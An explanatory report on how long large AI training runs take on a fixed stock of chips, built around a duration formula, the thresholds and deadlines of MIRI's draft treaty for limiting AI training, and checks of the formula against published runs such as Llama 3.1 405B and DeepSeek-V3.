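# How long a frontier-scale AI training run takes on a fixed stock of chips

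## What determines how long a training run takes, and why would a treaty need to know?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. For the largest models, it occupies thousands of specialized processors for weeks or months. Its length depends on how much computation the model takes, how many processors the developer has, and how fast they work in practice. Developers care about this mainly because processor time costs money. Governments would need to know it if they agreed to limit the training of powerful AI, because anyone who discovered a secret run would have to act before it finished.

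No such agreement is in force, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share that expectation, because its thresholds and deadlines are specific enough to use in calculations.

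### What the chips compute

A large language model is a long list of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions to trillions of them in the biggest systems. The weights determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training adjusts the weights in steps. In each step, the processors run a new batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that followed, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make those changes.

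Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication, so it is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, at 3e24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros). OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model above 1e25 FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Confusing them, like confusing kilometres with kilometres per hour, is the easiest way to get a training time wrong.

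Pre-training is a model's initial training on huge general datasets, and post-training is any training that follows. An important kind of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The draft treaty counts all of these as training runs. It also sets a separate, stricter limit of 1e23 FLOP on post-training, aimed at models that already existed when the agreement began. The weights of many of these models are public, so nobody can stop people from using them, but a limit can still prevent large modifications.

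### Chips and their speed

The processors are AI accelerators, called "chips" here. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, and each draws about 700 watts. The H100's peak throughput, the maximum speed Nvidia states, is about 989 trillion FLOP/s for dense arithmetic on 16-bit numbers.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many binary digits, or bits, it spends on each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and eight bits only 256, but an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A developer who manages to train in 8-bit without making the model worse can therefore finish in as little as half the time, and a verifier who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would expect the run to end much later than it does. Under the draft's counting rule, inspectors would count either the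 raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Each 8-bit operation would therefore count as much as a 16-bit one, and a developer training in 8-bit would reach the permitted total sooner.

To compare chips of different makes, Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, which they set at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. They also express it as a score of 15,840, which is the speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so its score is the same in both. The unit leaves out other things that affect training, such as how quickly a chip can read its memory. The drafters judge that these matter less than operations per second. That simplification is reasonable for a treaty but less accurate for predicting when a training run will finish.

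A single chip is too slow to train a large model. On the drafters' figures, one H100 would need 11,691 days, about 32 years, to perform 1e24 FLOP. Developers therefore divide each step among thousands of chips, which exchange their results over the interconnect, the links between chips within a server, within a site or between sites. In the draft, chips in separate server boxes count as one networked cluster if the links between the boxes carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could use this dependence on fast links to restrict training, by letting, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only very slowly with anything outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because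 answers are short text, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run, where chips must exchange corrections to the weights.

The standard way of combining results is synchronous training, in which all chips finish a step before any starts the next. If 9,999 chips need ten seconds for their share of a step and one chip needs eleven, the step takes eleven seconds and the faster chips wait for one second. A slow link between chips also delays the whole step, and a broken chip can stop the whole run.

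The time a training run takes is the computation it requires divided by the speed the chips achieve together, which is always below the sum of their peak speeds. The time grows in proportion to the computation, but using twice as many chips halves it only if the network and software let each chip run as fast as before.

The amount of computation required also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. The estimate includes sudden jumps, such as a 7.2-fold reduction from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the yearly trend held under a treaty, the same chips would reach the same capability in a third of the time after one year and a ninth after two. This is the drafters' main reason for restricting research on training methods as well as the size of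 runs. A verifier who cannot rule out secret research has to assume that any estimate of the required computation will go out of date.

### Why the stock of chips would be fixed

A company whose run is going too slowly can rent more chips, but a party hiding a run from treaty monitors would find that much harder. Under Article VI of the draft, monitors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility. The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

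If that monitoring worked, a hidden stock could consist only of chips that predated the agreement and that their owners had never declared or smugglers had already moved. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that once no new chips can enter unmonitored channels, inspectors need to look for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and some of the other 4.5 million could be in hidden facilities.

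A government might keep such a stock without a settled plan to use it. Scher and colleagues expect Beijing and Washington each to assume that the other is hiding chips, which would give both a motive to hold some in reserve. The drafters think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist today, but that this could change as governments come to see advanced AI as a strategic matter.

A fixed stock is still an idealization. Chips fail during long runs, and an owner who cannot buy replacements ends up with fewer than at the start. Chips that escaped production monitoring would add to the stock and shorten the run. The assumption is useful because it rules out adding chips, the easiest way to save time, so the end date depends only on the size of the run and the speed the chips achieve.

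### The thresholds and the register

The draft requires monitoring of training runs from 1e22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and forbids new training above 1e24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). DeepSeek-V3's training run used about three times the Strict Threshold. The drafters chose a limit below what they consider dangerous with current algorithms, partly as a buffer against better ones. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and operations are comparatively easy to count.

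Counting operations requires knowing where the chips are, so Article V covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must move such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, number and interconnect. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of planned chip transfers. Because these updates would be a slow way to detect a training run, the draft adds continuous on-site verification of what the declared chips are doing.

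The figure of 16 comes from a calculation of training time. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict Threshold. Anyone with a cluster just under the limit could do a small run unobserved, but few would wait long enough to complete a forbidden one.

The same reasoning shapes the order in which authorities would find existing clusters. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the Strict Threshold in 1.2 days, and the plan is to have clusters of that size under monitoring by day 1. For 1,000 chips the time is 11.7 days and the deadline is day 10; for 100 chips, 116.9 days and day 100. Each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run begun on the first day. This doesn't hold for the largest clusters, since 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours.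 For these, Scher and colleagues rely on the buildings and power supply being hard to hide. Their calculation also assumes that 16 chips and 100,000 chips both run at 50 percent of peak speed, which probably overstates what the larger cluster could do. They call the figure "realistic but optimistic", and overestimating speed is the safer error for a verifier.

A run that just crosses 1e24 FLOP would be illegal but would not give its owner a lead, because dozens of existing models are above 1e25 FLOP. A party that broke the agreement to gain an advantage would presumably use far more compute than those models did, unless secret research had made its training much more efficient. The run that most needs stopping would therefore take far longer than the shortest illegal run, which gives verifiers more time to find it.

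### The race between completion and response

A covert run is one that breaks an agreement and is hidden from the other parties. Verifiers have to notice it, confirm what they have noticed and respond before the last training step. The time available for this is the detection window. Once training ends, the run's owner can copy the finished weights, move them and use them on far fewer chips than the training required. Scher and colleagues argue for this reason that enforcement has to come before a dangerous model exists, since afterwards governments would have to police inference, the everyday running of finished models, with much more invasive controls. Developers also save copies of the model during training, so even a response on the final day would leave a nearly finished model behind.

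How quickly verifiers notice a run depends on where the chips are. At a declared site, they can attach instruments. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter outside the chips detected synchronous training hidden within a declared inference workload, usually within a day. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection for a day in about one run in seven, but needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. On a fixed stock of chips, that would nearly double the length of the run and give the meter many more days to detect it.

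No meter tracks computing at an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones. The tools for finding them are intelligence agencies, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and satellite images. These are less predictable than meters, and any of them might expose a site in its first week or not for a year.

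The draft treaty sets short deadlines once a violation is suspected. The accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The explanation and the opening of the site together take about six days. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, which requires consensus between its initial members, the United States and China, so either could delay an inspection on its own territory. Outside emergencies, cyber operations or military strikes would also have to wait until after sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council, which can take far longer than six days to have any effect. Most of the detection window would go to noticing the run and deciding what to do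 about it, and neither stage can be scheduled in advance.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty, by leaving existing AI chips in place, shortens "breakout time", the interval between a party's decision to build superintelligence and its success. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable, and they trust verification and political will to make up for the shorter warning. This works only if a training run on the chips a party could hide would take longer than other governments need to find it and agree on a response.

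## How is the calendar time calculated?

A verifier can estimate how long a run would last from six quantities. With T as the calendar time in seconds, the formula is:

T = C / (N × P × U × E × S)

- C is the computation the model requires, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- P is the peak throughput of one chip, in FLOP/s.
- U is utilization, the share of peak throughput that goes into computation the model needs while the run is making progress.
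- E is effective training time, the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress that is kept. Failures and restarts lower it.
- S is learning efficiency, the share of the computation done that a single well-connected cluster would have needed for the same model quality. It is 1 for such a cluster and can be lower when the chips are split between distant sites.

N × P is the speed of the whole stock if every chip ran at its rated maximum. Multiplying by U gives the speed during training. Multiplying by E gives the average speed over the whole calendar period, including stoppages. Multiplying by S leaves only the computation that improves the model as much as it should. Dividing T by 86,400 converts seconds to days.

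The arithmetic is easy, but the answer can be wrong by a factor of two or three if the inputs come from sources that count differently.

### Counting the operations

Researchers can estimate C from the number of parameters (weights) in a model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

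The backward pass calculates how to correct the parameters. For each parameter, the chip calculates how the prediction error depends on the parameter and on the input it multiplies. The chip needs the second result to pass the correction back to earlier layers. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token. The chips update the parameters only once per batch, often after millions of tokens, so the update adds almost no computation.

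The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count, which researchers often write as 6ND. Here N is the number of parameters, not the number of chips as in the duration formula above, and D is the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15e23 FLOP.

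The rule leaves out part of attention, in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, and the compute they take grows with the length of the text. The appendix to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the omission is. If a model represents each token by h numbers and trains on sequences of s tokens, a standard layer has 12h² parameters. Its forward pass takes 24h² FLOP per token, and the comparisons add 4sh, which is a fraction s/(6h) of that. For GPT-3, with h at 12,288 and s at 2,048, the fraction is 2.8 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the same omission at about 2 percent for its model's pre-training.

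Attention adds proportionally more computation when the training texts are long. At GPT-3's width, training entirely on sequences of 131,072 tokens would add 178 percent to C. Kaplan and colleagues count half as much attention work, which would make the addition 89 percent. Their count is right if the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which a model predicting the next word can't use. By the approximation in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the percentage added at a given text length is inversely proportional to the cube root of model size, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters would need a tenth of the correction.

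A smaller difference between methods is whether they count the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which counts them, mentions a case where two methods gave 5.76e23 and 6.3e23 FLOP, about 9 percent apart. For ordinary pre-training on short texts, the error from the rule of 6 will matter far less to a verifier than not knowing the model's size.

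For a mixture-of-experts model, C depends on the active parameters, those that each token uses, rather than the total. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the chips do no arithmetic for the rest. If a model has a trillion parameters but activates 50 billion per token, using the full trillion makes C twenty times too large. Software defaults can introduce this mistake. For example, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of performance tests for AI infrastructure, uses the active count in its utilization formula but substitutes the total when the active count is unavailable.

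### Why some formulas have an 8

Narayanan and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, give their own formula for training time:

T = 8 × tokens × parameters / (chips × achieved FLOP/s per chip)

The figure of 8 includes recomputation, which saves memory. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and a large model produces more of them than the chips can comfortably store. The software can discard most of them and run the forward pass again when it needs them. This adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 to 8.

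The chips perform those extra operations, but the model learns nothing more from them, so there are two measures of utilization. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines model FLOP utilization, or MFU, as the operations in one forward and one backward pass, divided by the time taken and by peak throughput. Hardware FLOP utilization is calculated the same way but counts every operation the chips performed, including repeated ones. U in the duration formula is MFU.

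Either measure gives the right time when paired with the matching count of operations. Narayanan and colleagues calculated that 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each running at 140 trillion FLOP/s with recomputation included, would train GPT-3 in 34 days. Of that, 105 trillion FLOP/s went to operations the model needed. Using 105 trillion with 6 operations per parameter per token, which excludes recomputation, also gives 34 days. Mismatched pairs give the wrong time: 25 days for 6 operations with 140 trillion, and 45 days for 8 operations with 105 trillion.

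This mistake is easy to make because published percentages don't always come with a definition. For models of 18 to 76 billion parameters, the Nvidia group reported 43 to 45 percent of peak. Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, converted these to MFU and got 34 to 35 percent.

Hardware utilization can be a poor guide to training speed. A later improvement, described in 2022 work on recomputation, cut the time per training step of a trillion-parameter model from 94.4 to 71.5 seconds by repeating only selected operations that take little compute. Hardware utilization afterwards was 57.0 percent and MFU was 56.3 percent. By the same arithmetic, hardware utilization before the change would also have been about 57 percent, with MFU near 43 percent, even though each step took 32 percent longer.

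The "GPU busy" percentage in Nvidia's standard monitoring program is even less informative. (Nvidia's chips are usually called GPUs, short for graphics processing units.) The percentage measures the share of time in which a chip was running at least one program, however slowly, so a chip waiting for data inside a communication routine can register as fully busy. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) splits hardware utilization into the share of time that operations are running and the share of peak speed they reach while running. If operations run 95 percent of the time at 42 percent of peak speed, hardware utilization is 40 percent. A verifier who used 95 percent as U would expect the run to take less than half as long as it does.

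Monitors at a declared site could get a better estimate of hardware utilization by multiplying two readings built into Nvidia chips: the fraction of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units are working, and the chip's current clock speed relative to its maximum. This method, described in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), requires no information about the model. The Nvidia researchers compared its estimates with the MFU that developers' software had reported for 608 training jobs. The correlation was 0.53, and it rose to 0.78 when they removed 82 jobs affected by two errors in how the software counted operations.

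One of those jobs, which was training a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips, had a reported MFU of 54 percent, apparently among the best in Nvidia's fleet. The hardware readings indicated 26 percent. The software had assumed that the experts worked on 2,048 numbers per token, but the model first compressed them to 512. With the operation count corrected, MFU was 18 percent. Using the reported 54 percent with a correct value of C would have predicted a third of the actual training time. If C had contained the same error, the two mistakes would have cancelled, because T depends on C divided by U. A verifier who receives a utilization figure should therefore ask for the operation count behind it.

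### Choosing the peak throughput

Pedersen and colleagues calculate the H100's peak from its design, multiplying 132 processing units by 4,096 operations per unit per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second to get 989.4 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The rest of the chip can run at up to 1.98 billion cycles per second, and using that number by mistake makes the peak 8 percent too high.

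A bigger mistake is to take the wrong figure from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes "sparsity", which lets the chip skip half the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero. Ordinary training doesn't produce weights like that, so the correct figure is the dense one, 989 trillion. *MoE Expert Execution in Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), a study of hardware for running models, specifies in a footnote that it uses dense peaks rather than "sparsity-inflated datasheet peaks". Combining the sparse figure with a utilization measured against the dense one halves the estimated time.

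The dense 8-bit peak is almost the same number, 1,978 trillion operations per second, but a training run can use this one. A utilization of 40 percent therefore gives a chip's speed only when the number format is known. If the percentage refers to the 8-bit peak, each chip performs 791 trillion useful operations per second. If it refers to the 16-bit peak, each chip performs 396 trillion and the run takes twice as long.

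Many runs use several number formats at once. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak for these runs by adding up the time each part of the work would take at its own maximum speed, then dividing the total number of operations by that time. If half the operations are in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, the effective peak of an H100 is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. The simple average, 1,484 trillion, is too high because the slower 16-bit half takes two-thirds of the time.

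They applied this method to a run on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The developers switched to 16-bit alone during some periods of debugging. The speed per chip stayed roughly the same, but reported MFU rose because it was calculated against the lower peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic. The completion date depends on P × U, the speed each chip achieves, so a verifier who can measure that speed directly doesn't need to know P or U separately.

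### Counting downtime once

U and E both lower the average speed, and some published utilization figures already include some of the losses that E is meant to cover. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a pre-training MFU of 21 percent in steady operation and 18 percent averaged over all executed steps. The average is lower because the steps after each restart were slow. A verifier can set U to 21 percent and account for the slow steps in E, or set U to 18 percent and leave them out of E. Setting U to 18 percent and also lowering E for the slow steps counts them twice, which makes the estimated run about 17 percent too long.

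Whether a utilization figure needs a separate E usually depends on how the researchers measured it. Hagemann and colleagues timed each configuration for ten steps and discarded the first, so their percentages exclude time lost to breakdowns, and E has to account for it. If someone instead divides all the tokens in a run by the calendar time from start to finish, the result already includes every stoppage, and E should be 1.

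Counting downtime twice is a more dangerous mistake than using the sparse peak, because it makes the verifier expect the run to finish later than it will, rather than earlier.

### The reference case

The run used for comparison from here on requires 5e26 FLOP and has 100,000 H100s, working in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. E and S are both 1, so it loses no time to failures and no learning to distance. At full peak speed, the chips would finish in 58.5 days. At 40 percent, the time is:

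T = 5e26 / (100,000 × 989e12 × 0.40) = 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

Such a stock performs about 3.4e24 FLOP per day. If it lost 10 percent of calendar time to failures, E would be 0.9 and the run would take 163 days. If a fifth of the computation also did not improve the model because the chips were far apart, S would be 0.8 and the run would take 203 days.

The following table gives ideal durations for other chip stocks and run sizes, assuming the same 40 percent utilization and no other losses. The two smaller runs are roughly the size of those that produced GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

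| Chip stock | 2.1e25 FLOP | 3.8e25 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 61 days | 111 days | 1,463 days (4 years) |
| 100,000 H100s | 6.1 days | 11 days | 146 days |
| 500,000 H100s | 1.2 days | 2.2 days | 29 days |

As in the draft treaty's calculation, assuming equal utilization in every row probably underestimates the time the largest stock would need. Even so, the times vary widely. A government with 10,000 hidden chips would need four years for the largest run, while one with 500,000 would need a month. Four years is long enough for many inspections and for much better algorithms to appear.

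In the reference case, a training run would take seven hours to reach the draft treaty's Strict Threshold, while the drafters calculated less than three. The drafters assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which together make the same chips 2.5 times as fast. A detection window based on the reference case would therefore be too long to catch a violator who achieved both.

### How uncertainty in the inputs carries through

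T is proportional to C and inversely proportional to each of the other factors. The effect of an error in an assumed value depends on the ratio of the true value to the assumed one, so equal changes in percentage points have unequal effects. Raising utilization in the reference case from 40 to 50 percent saves 29 days, while lowering it to 30 percent adds 49.

For the same reason, it's easier to treat uncertainty as a factor than as a number of days. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

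log T = log C − log N − log P − log U − log E − log S

On a logarithmic scale, an estimate 1.5 times too high is as far from the truth as one 1.5 times too low. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel others, and the usual way to combine them is to square the logarithm of each error factor, add the squares, take the square root, and convert back from the logarithm.

As an illustration, suppose a verifier is equally confident that the estimate of C is right to within a factor of 1.5, the number of chips to within 1.3, utilization to within 1.25 and effective training time to within 1.05. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is about 1.7, so a central estimate of 146 days has a range of about 86 to 250 days. If every error pushed the estimate in the same direction, the factor would be about 2.6 and the range 57 to 374 days.

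The width of the range depends mostly on the largest uncertainty. If the verifier learned C exactly, the combined factor would fall from 1.7 to 1.4, and the early end of the range would move from 86 to 103 days. Learning E exactly would make almost no difference. Intelligence about the size of the planned run or the number of chips would therefore narrow the range much more than a precise failure rate.

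The assumption that errors in the inputs are independent will sometimes be wrong. An owner with an excellent engineering team may get both higher utilization and fewer failures than assumed, and both would shorten the run. Errors can also offset each other when the number format is uncertain, since switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles P but may lower U. A verifier who suspects that several inputs could be wrong together in the violator's favour should plan for closer to 57 days than 86.

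## Do published runs agree with the calculation?

A verifier can test the formula on past training runs, as long as the inputs were not calculated from the duration. The best cases are models whose developers disclosed the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the time spent on a stated number of chips. The amount of computation can be calculated from the parameters and tokens alone, so the predicted duration could differ from the reported one. For GPT-4 and several other famous models, outsiders estimated the computation from the duration, so putting that estimate into the formula only returns the duration they started with.

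Each prediction below assumes, as in the reference case, that the chips run at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak and lose no time to failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 16-bit peaks of 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100 and 2,250 trillion for the newer B200, two other Nvidia chips used in these runs. The guide also gives utilization above 40 percent as a target, so the 40 percent assumption describes a project that is going well.

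### Llama 3.1 405B

The best-documented large run produced Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8e25 FLOP. This matches the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s at 38 to 43 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. With all 16,384 chips, the formula gives 68 days at 40 percent utilization and 63 to 71 days across Meta's range.

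The paper also gives a figure of 54 days, which is a "snapshot period" over which Meta counted interruptions, not the length of the run. Finishing in 54 days would have required 50 percent utilization with no stoppages, and Meta reports no stage with utilization that high.

Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model, provides a better measure of the whole run. It lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter version. Spread over 16,384 chips, that is 78 days, about 16 percent longer than the prediction.

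Several things could account for the extra ten days. Meta reports that more than 90 percent of elapsed time went into useful training, so failures and maintenance could have stretched 68 days to as many as 75. Meta also finished pre-training with about 800 billion tokens of long texts, in sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. Its description suggests that the 15.6 trillion tokens, and therefore the 3.8e25 FLOP, don't include these. They would add 5 percent to the compute by the rule of 6, or as much as 12 percent with attention included if every sequence had been the maximum length.

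The rule of 6 may also be slightly too low for the ordinary texts. In its instructions for testing this model's training speed, Nvidia counts 2.17e16 FLOP for each 8,192-token sequence, 9 percent more than the 1.99e16 given by the rule of 6. If Meta used a similar count when it measured utilization, C should include the same 9 percent. Together, these corrections are more than enough to close the gap, though Meta's figures don't show how much each one contributed. It's also unclear whether the chip-hours include fine-tuning.

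The calendar time was probably longer than 78 days, because Meta ran part of the training on 8,192 chips, half the stock, where the same number of chip-hours takes twice as many days. If a quarter of the chip-hours had been run on 8,192 chips, for example, the training would have lasted 98 days.

Counting chips can also lead to an error in the other direction. Meta's cluster contained 24,576 H100s, but the run used at most two-thirds of them. An inspector who assumed that every chip in the cluster was working on the model would have predicted a run of 45 days.

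### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek disclosed enough about its V3 model to allow the same test on a much smaller stock of chips. Its technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800s, which is 54 days. The H800 is Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak throughput but slower links between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training therefore took 3.3e24 FLOP, close to the 3e24 that the treaty's drafters use.

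The formula gives 47 days at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, and the run took about 15 percent longer. Using the total parameter count instead of the active one would have given more than two years.

The error for DeepSeek is almost the same as for Llama, and dividing useful operations by chip-hours shows that both runs averaged 35 percent of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, which should have been up to twice as fast, and it reached only 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. A verifier who knew about the 8-bit arithmetic and assumed 40 percent of the 8-bit peak would have predicted 23 days, less than half the real time.

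The two models have different designs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number format. It does show that the format alone is a poor guide to speed. In this case, a verifier would have made a more accurate estimate by ignoring the 8-bit arithmetic.

### GPT-4 and the circular check

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, chip count or training time. The usual figures trace back to *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article by SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry. SemiAnalysis claims to have gathered its information "from many sources". Online summaries put the run at about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 percent utilization, with a total of about 2.15e25 FLOP.

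These numbers agree closely. At 32 percent of peak, 25,000 A100s would perform 2.16e25 FLOP in 100 days, and at 36 percent they would perform 2.18e25 in 90 days. But the agreement may not be independent support for the formula, because any one of the four figures follows from the other three. Someone may have calculated the utilization this way. Dividing 2.15e25 by the FLOP the chips could perform at peak speed gives 32 percent for 100 days and 35 percent for 90, almost exactly the leaked range.

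A second estimate of GPT-4's training compute doesn't settle the matter, because it also depends on the length of the run. In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25, marks the estimate as low-precision and explains that it comes from training hardware and duration. With that value and 34 percent utilization, the formula gives 92 days, but this mostly recovers the duration Epoch AI started with.

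Checking the calculation without circularity would require GPT-4's active parameters and token count from a reliable source. Until those are available, the compute estimate is only as certain as the utilization figure. If the chips had run at 50 percent utilization for 90 days, the total would have been 3.0e25 FLOP, over 40 percent more than Epoch's estimate.

The leaked utilization also appears to include time lost to failures. According to the summaries, it was low partly because breakdowns forced OpenAI to restart from saved checkpoints. Taking off another 10 percent for failures would count them twice and raise the prediction from 92 to 102 days.

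For the same reason, the Llama figure comparable to GPT-4's 32 to 36 percent is the 35 percent calculated from total chip-hours, not the 38 to 43 percent that Meta measured during training. If the leak is right, the two runs were about equally efficient on that basis.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates for Epoch that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Those runs total about 4.8e26 FLOP, so the site would take about a month to do a single run as large as the reference case if it used the chips as efficiently as it would for 23 separate runs. The calculation takes the figures for GPT-4's computation and its 90 to 100 days of training as given, so any errors in them carry over to the result.

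### GPT-4.5 and Grok-3

In a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile). Epoch AI based the chip count on satellite images of a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. For the duration, it assumed that training began in May and ended in September. A verifier would face a similar problem at an undeclared site, where the evidence would also come mainly from observing buildings and guessing at dates.

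On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would perform 2.6e26 FLOP in that time. If the errors in chip count and duration are independent, the range for total compute is roughly 1.5e26 to 4.6e26 FLOP.

Epoch's list of large models has a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 FLOP. For that much computation, the formula gives only 19 to 47 days. For both of Epoch's estimates to be right, average utilization would have to be between 5 and 21 percent, and only the top of that range looks plausible.

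The lower figure for computation is probably less reliable. Epoch marks it as low-precision and apparently inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose computation it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP instead of 3.8e25, and the estimate for an earlier DeepSeek model was more than four times the true figure. Epoch also notes that it has better evidence for GPT-4.5's chips and dates than for its FLOP.

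The chip count is also uncertain. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes an OpenAI employee who explains that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several. An estimate based on one site in Arizona could therefore miss some of the chips. With so much uncertainty on both sides, GPT-4.5 can neither confirm nor refute the formula.

Of the runs with estimated compute, the closest in size to the reference case is Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6e26 FLOP. Epoch calls this estimate high-precision and based it on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. Better inputs make the estimate more believable, but it still depends on the training time. Grok-3 therefore can't be used to test the calculation, for the same reason as GPT-4.

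### Runs from 2025 and 2026

Some developers of open or mid-sized models still publish usable numbers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the training of MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 34.7 billion active parameters. The main pre-training phase used 6.2e24 FLOP to process 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 GB200s at a single site. The GB200 is built around the B200 generation of chips, and the formula gives 9.8 days using the B200's peak throughput.

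Microsoft's figures imply that the run took about 21 days. The company reports 51 hours of overhead and 90.0 percent "goodput", which it defines as the ideal training time divided by the actual time. If the overhead accounts for the remaining tenth of the actual time, the run took 510 hours, as *MAI-1*, a page of notes on Microsoft's models, calculates. The predicted time was therefore too short by a factor of 2.2, the largest error among the runs whose computation is calculated from parameter and token counts.

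Most of the error comes from utilization. In the 459 hours left after subtracting overhead, each chip averaged 461 trillion useful operations per second, about 20 percent of the 16-bit peak. *MAI-1* also mentions 20 percent utilization for this series of runs. With 20 percent utilization and 90 percent effective training time, the formula gives 22 days.

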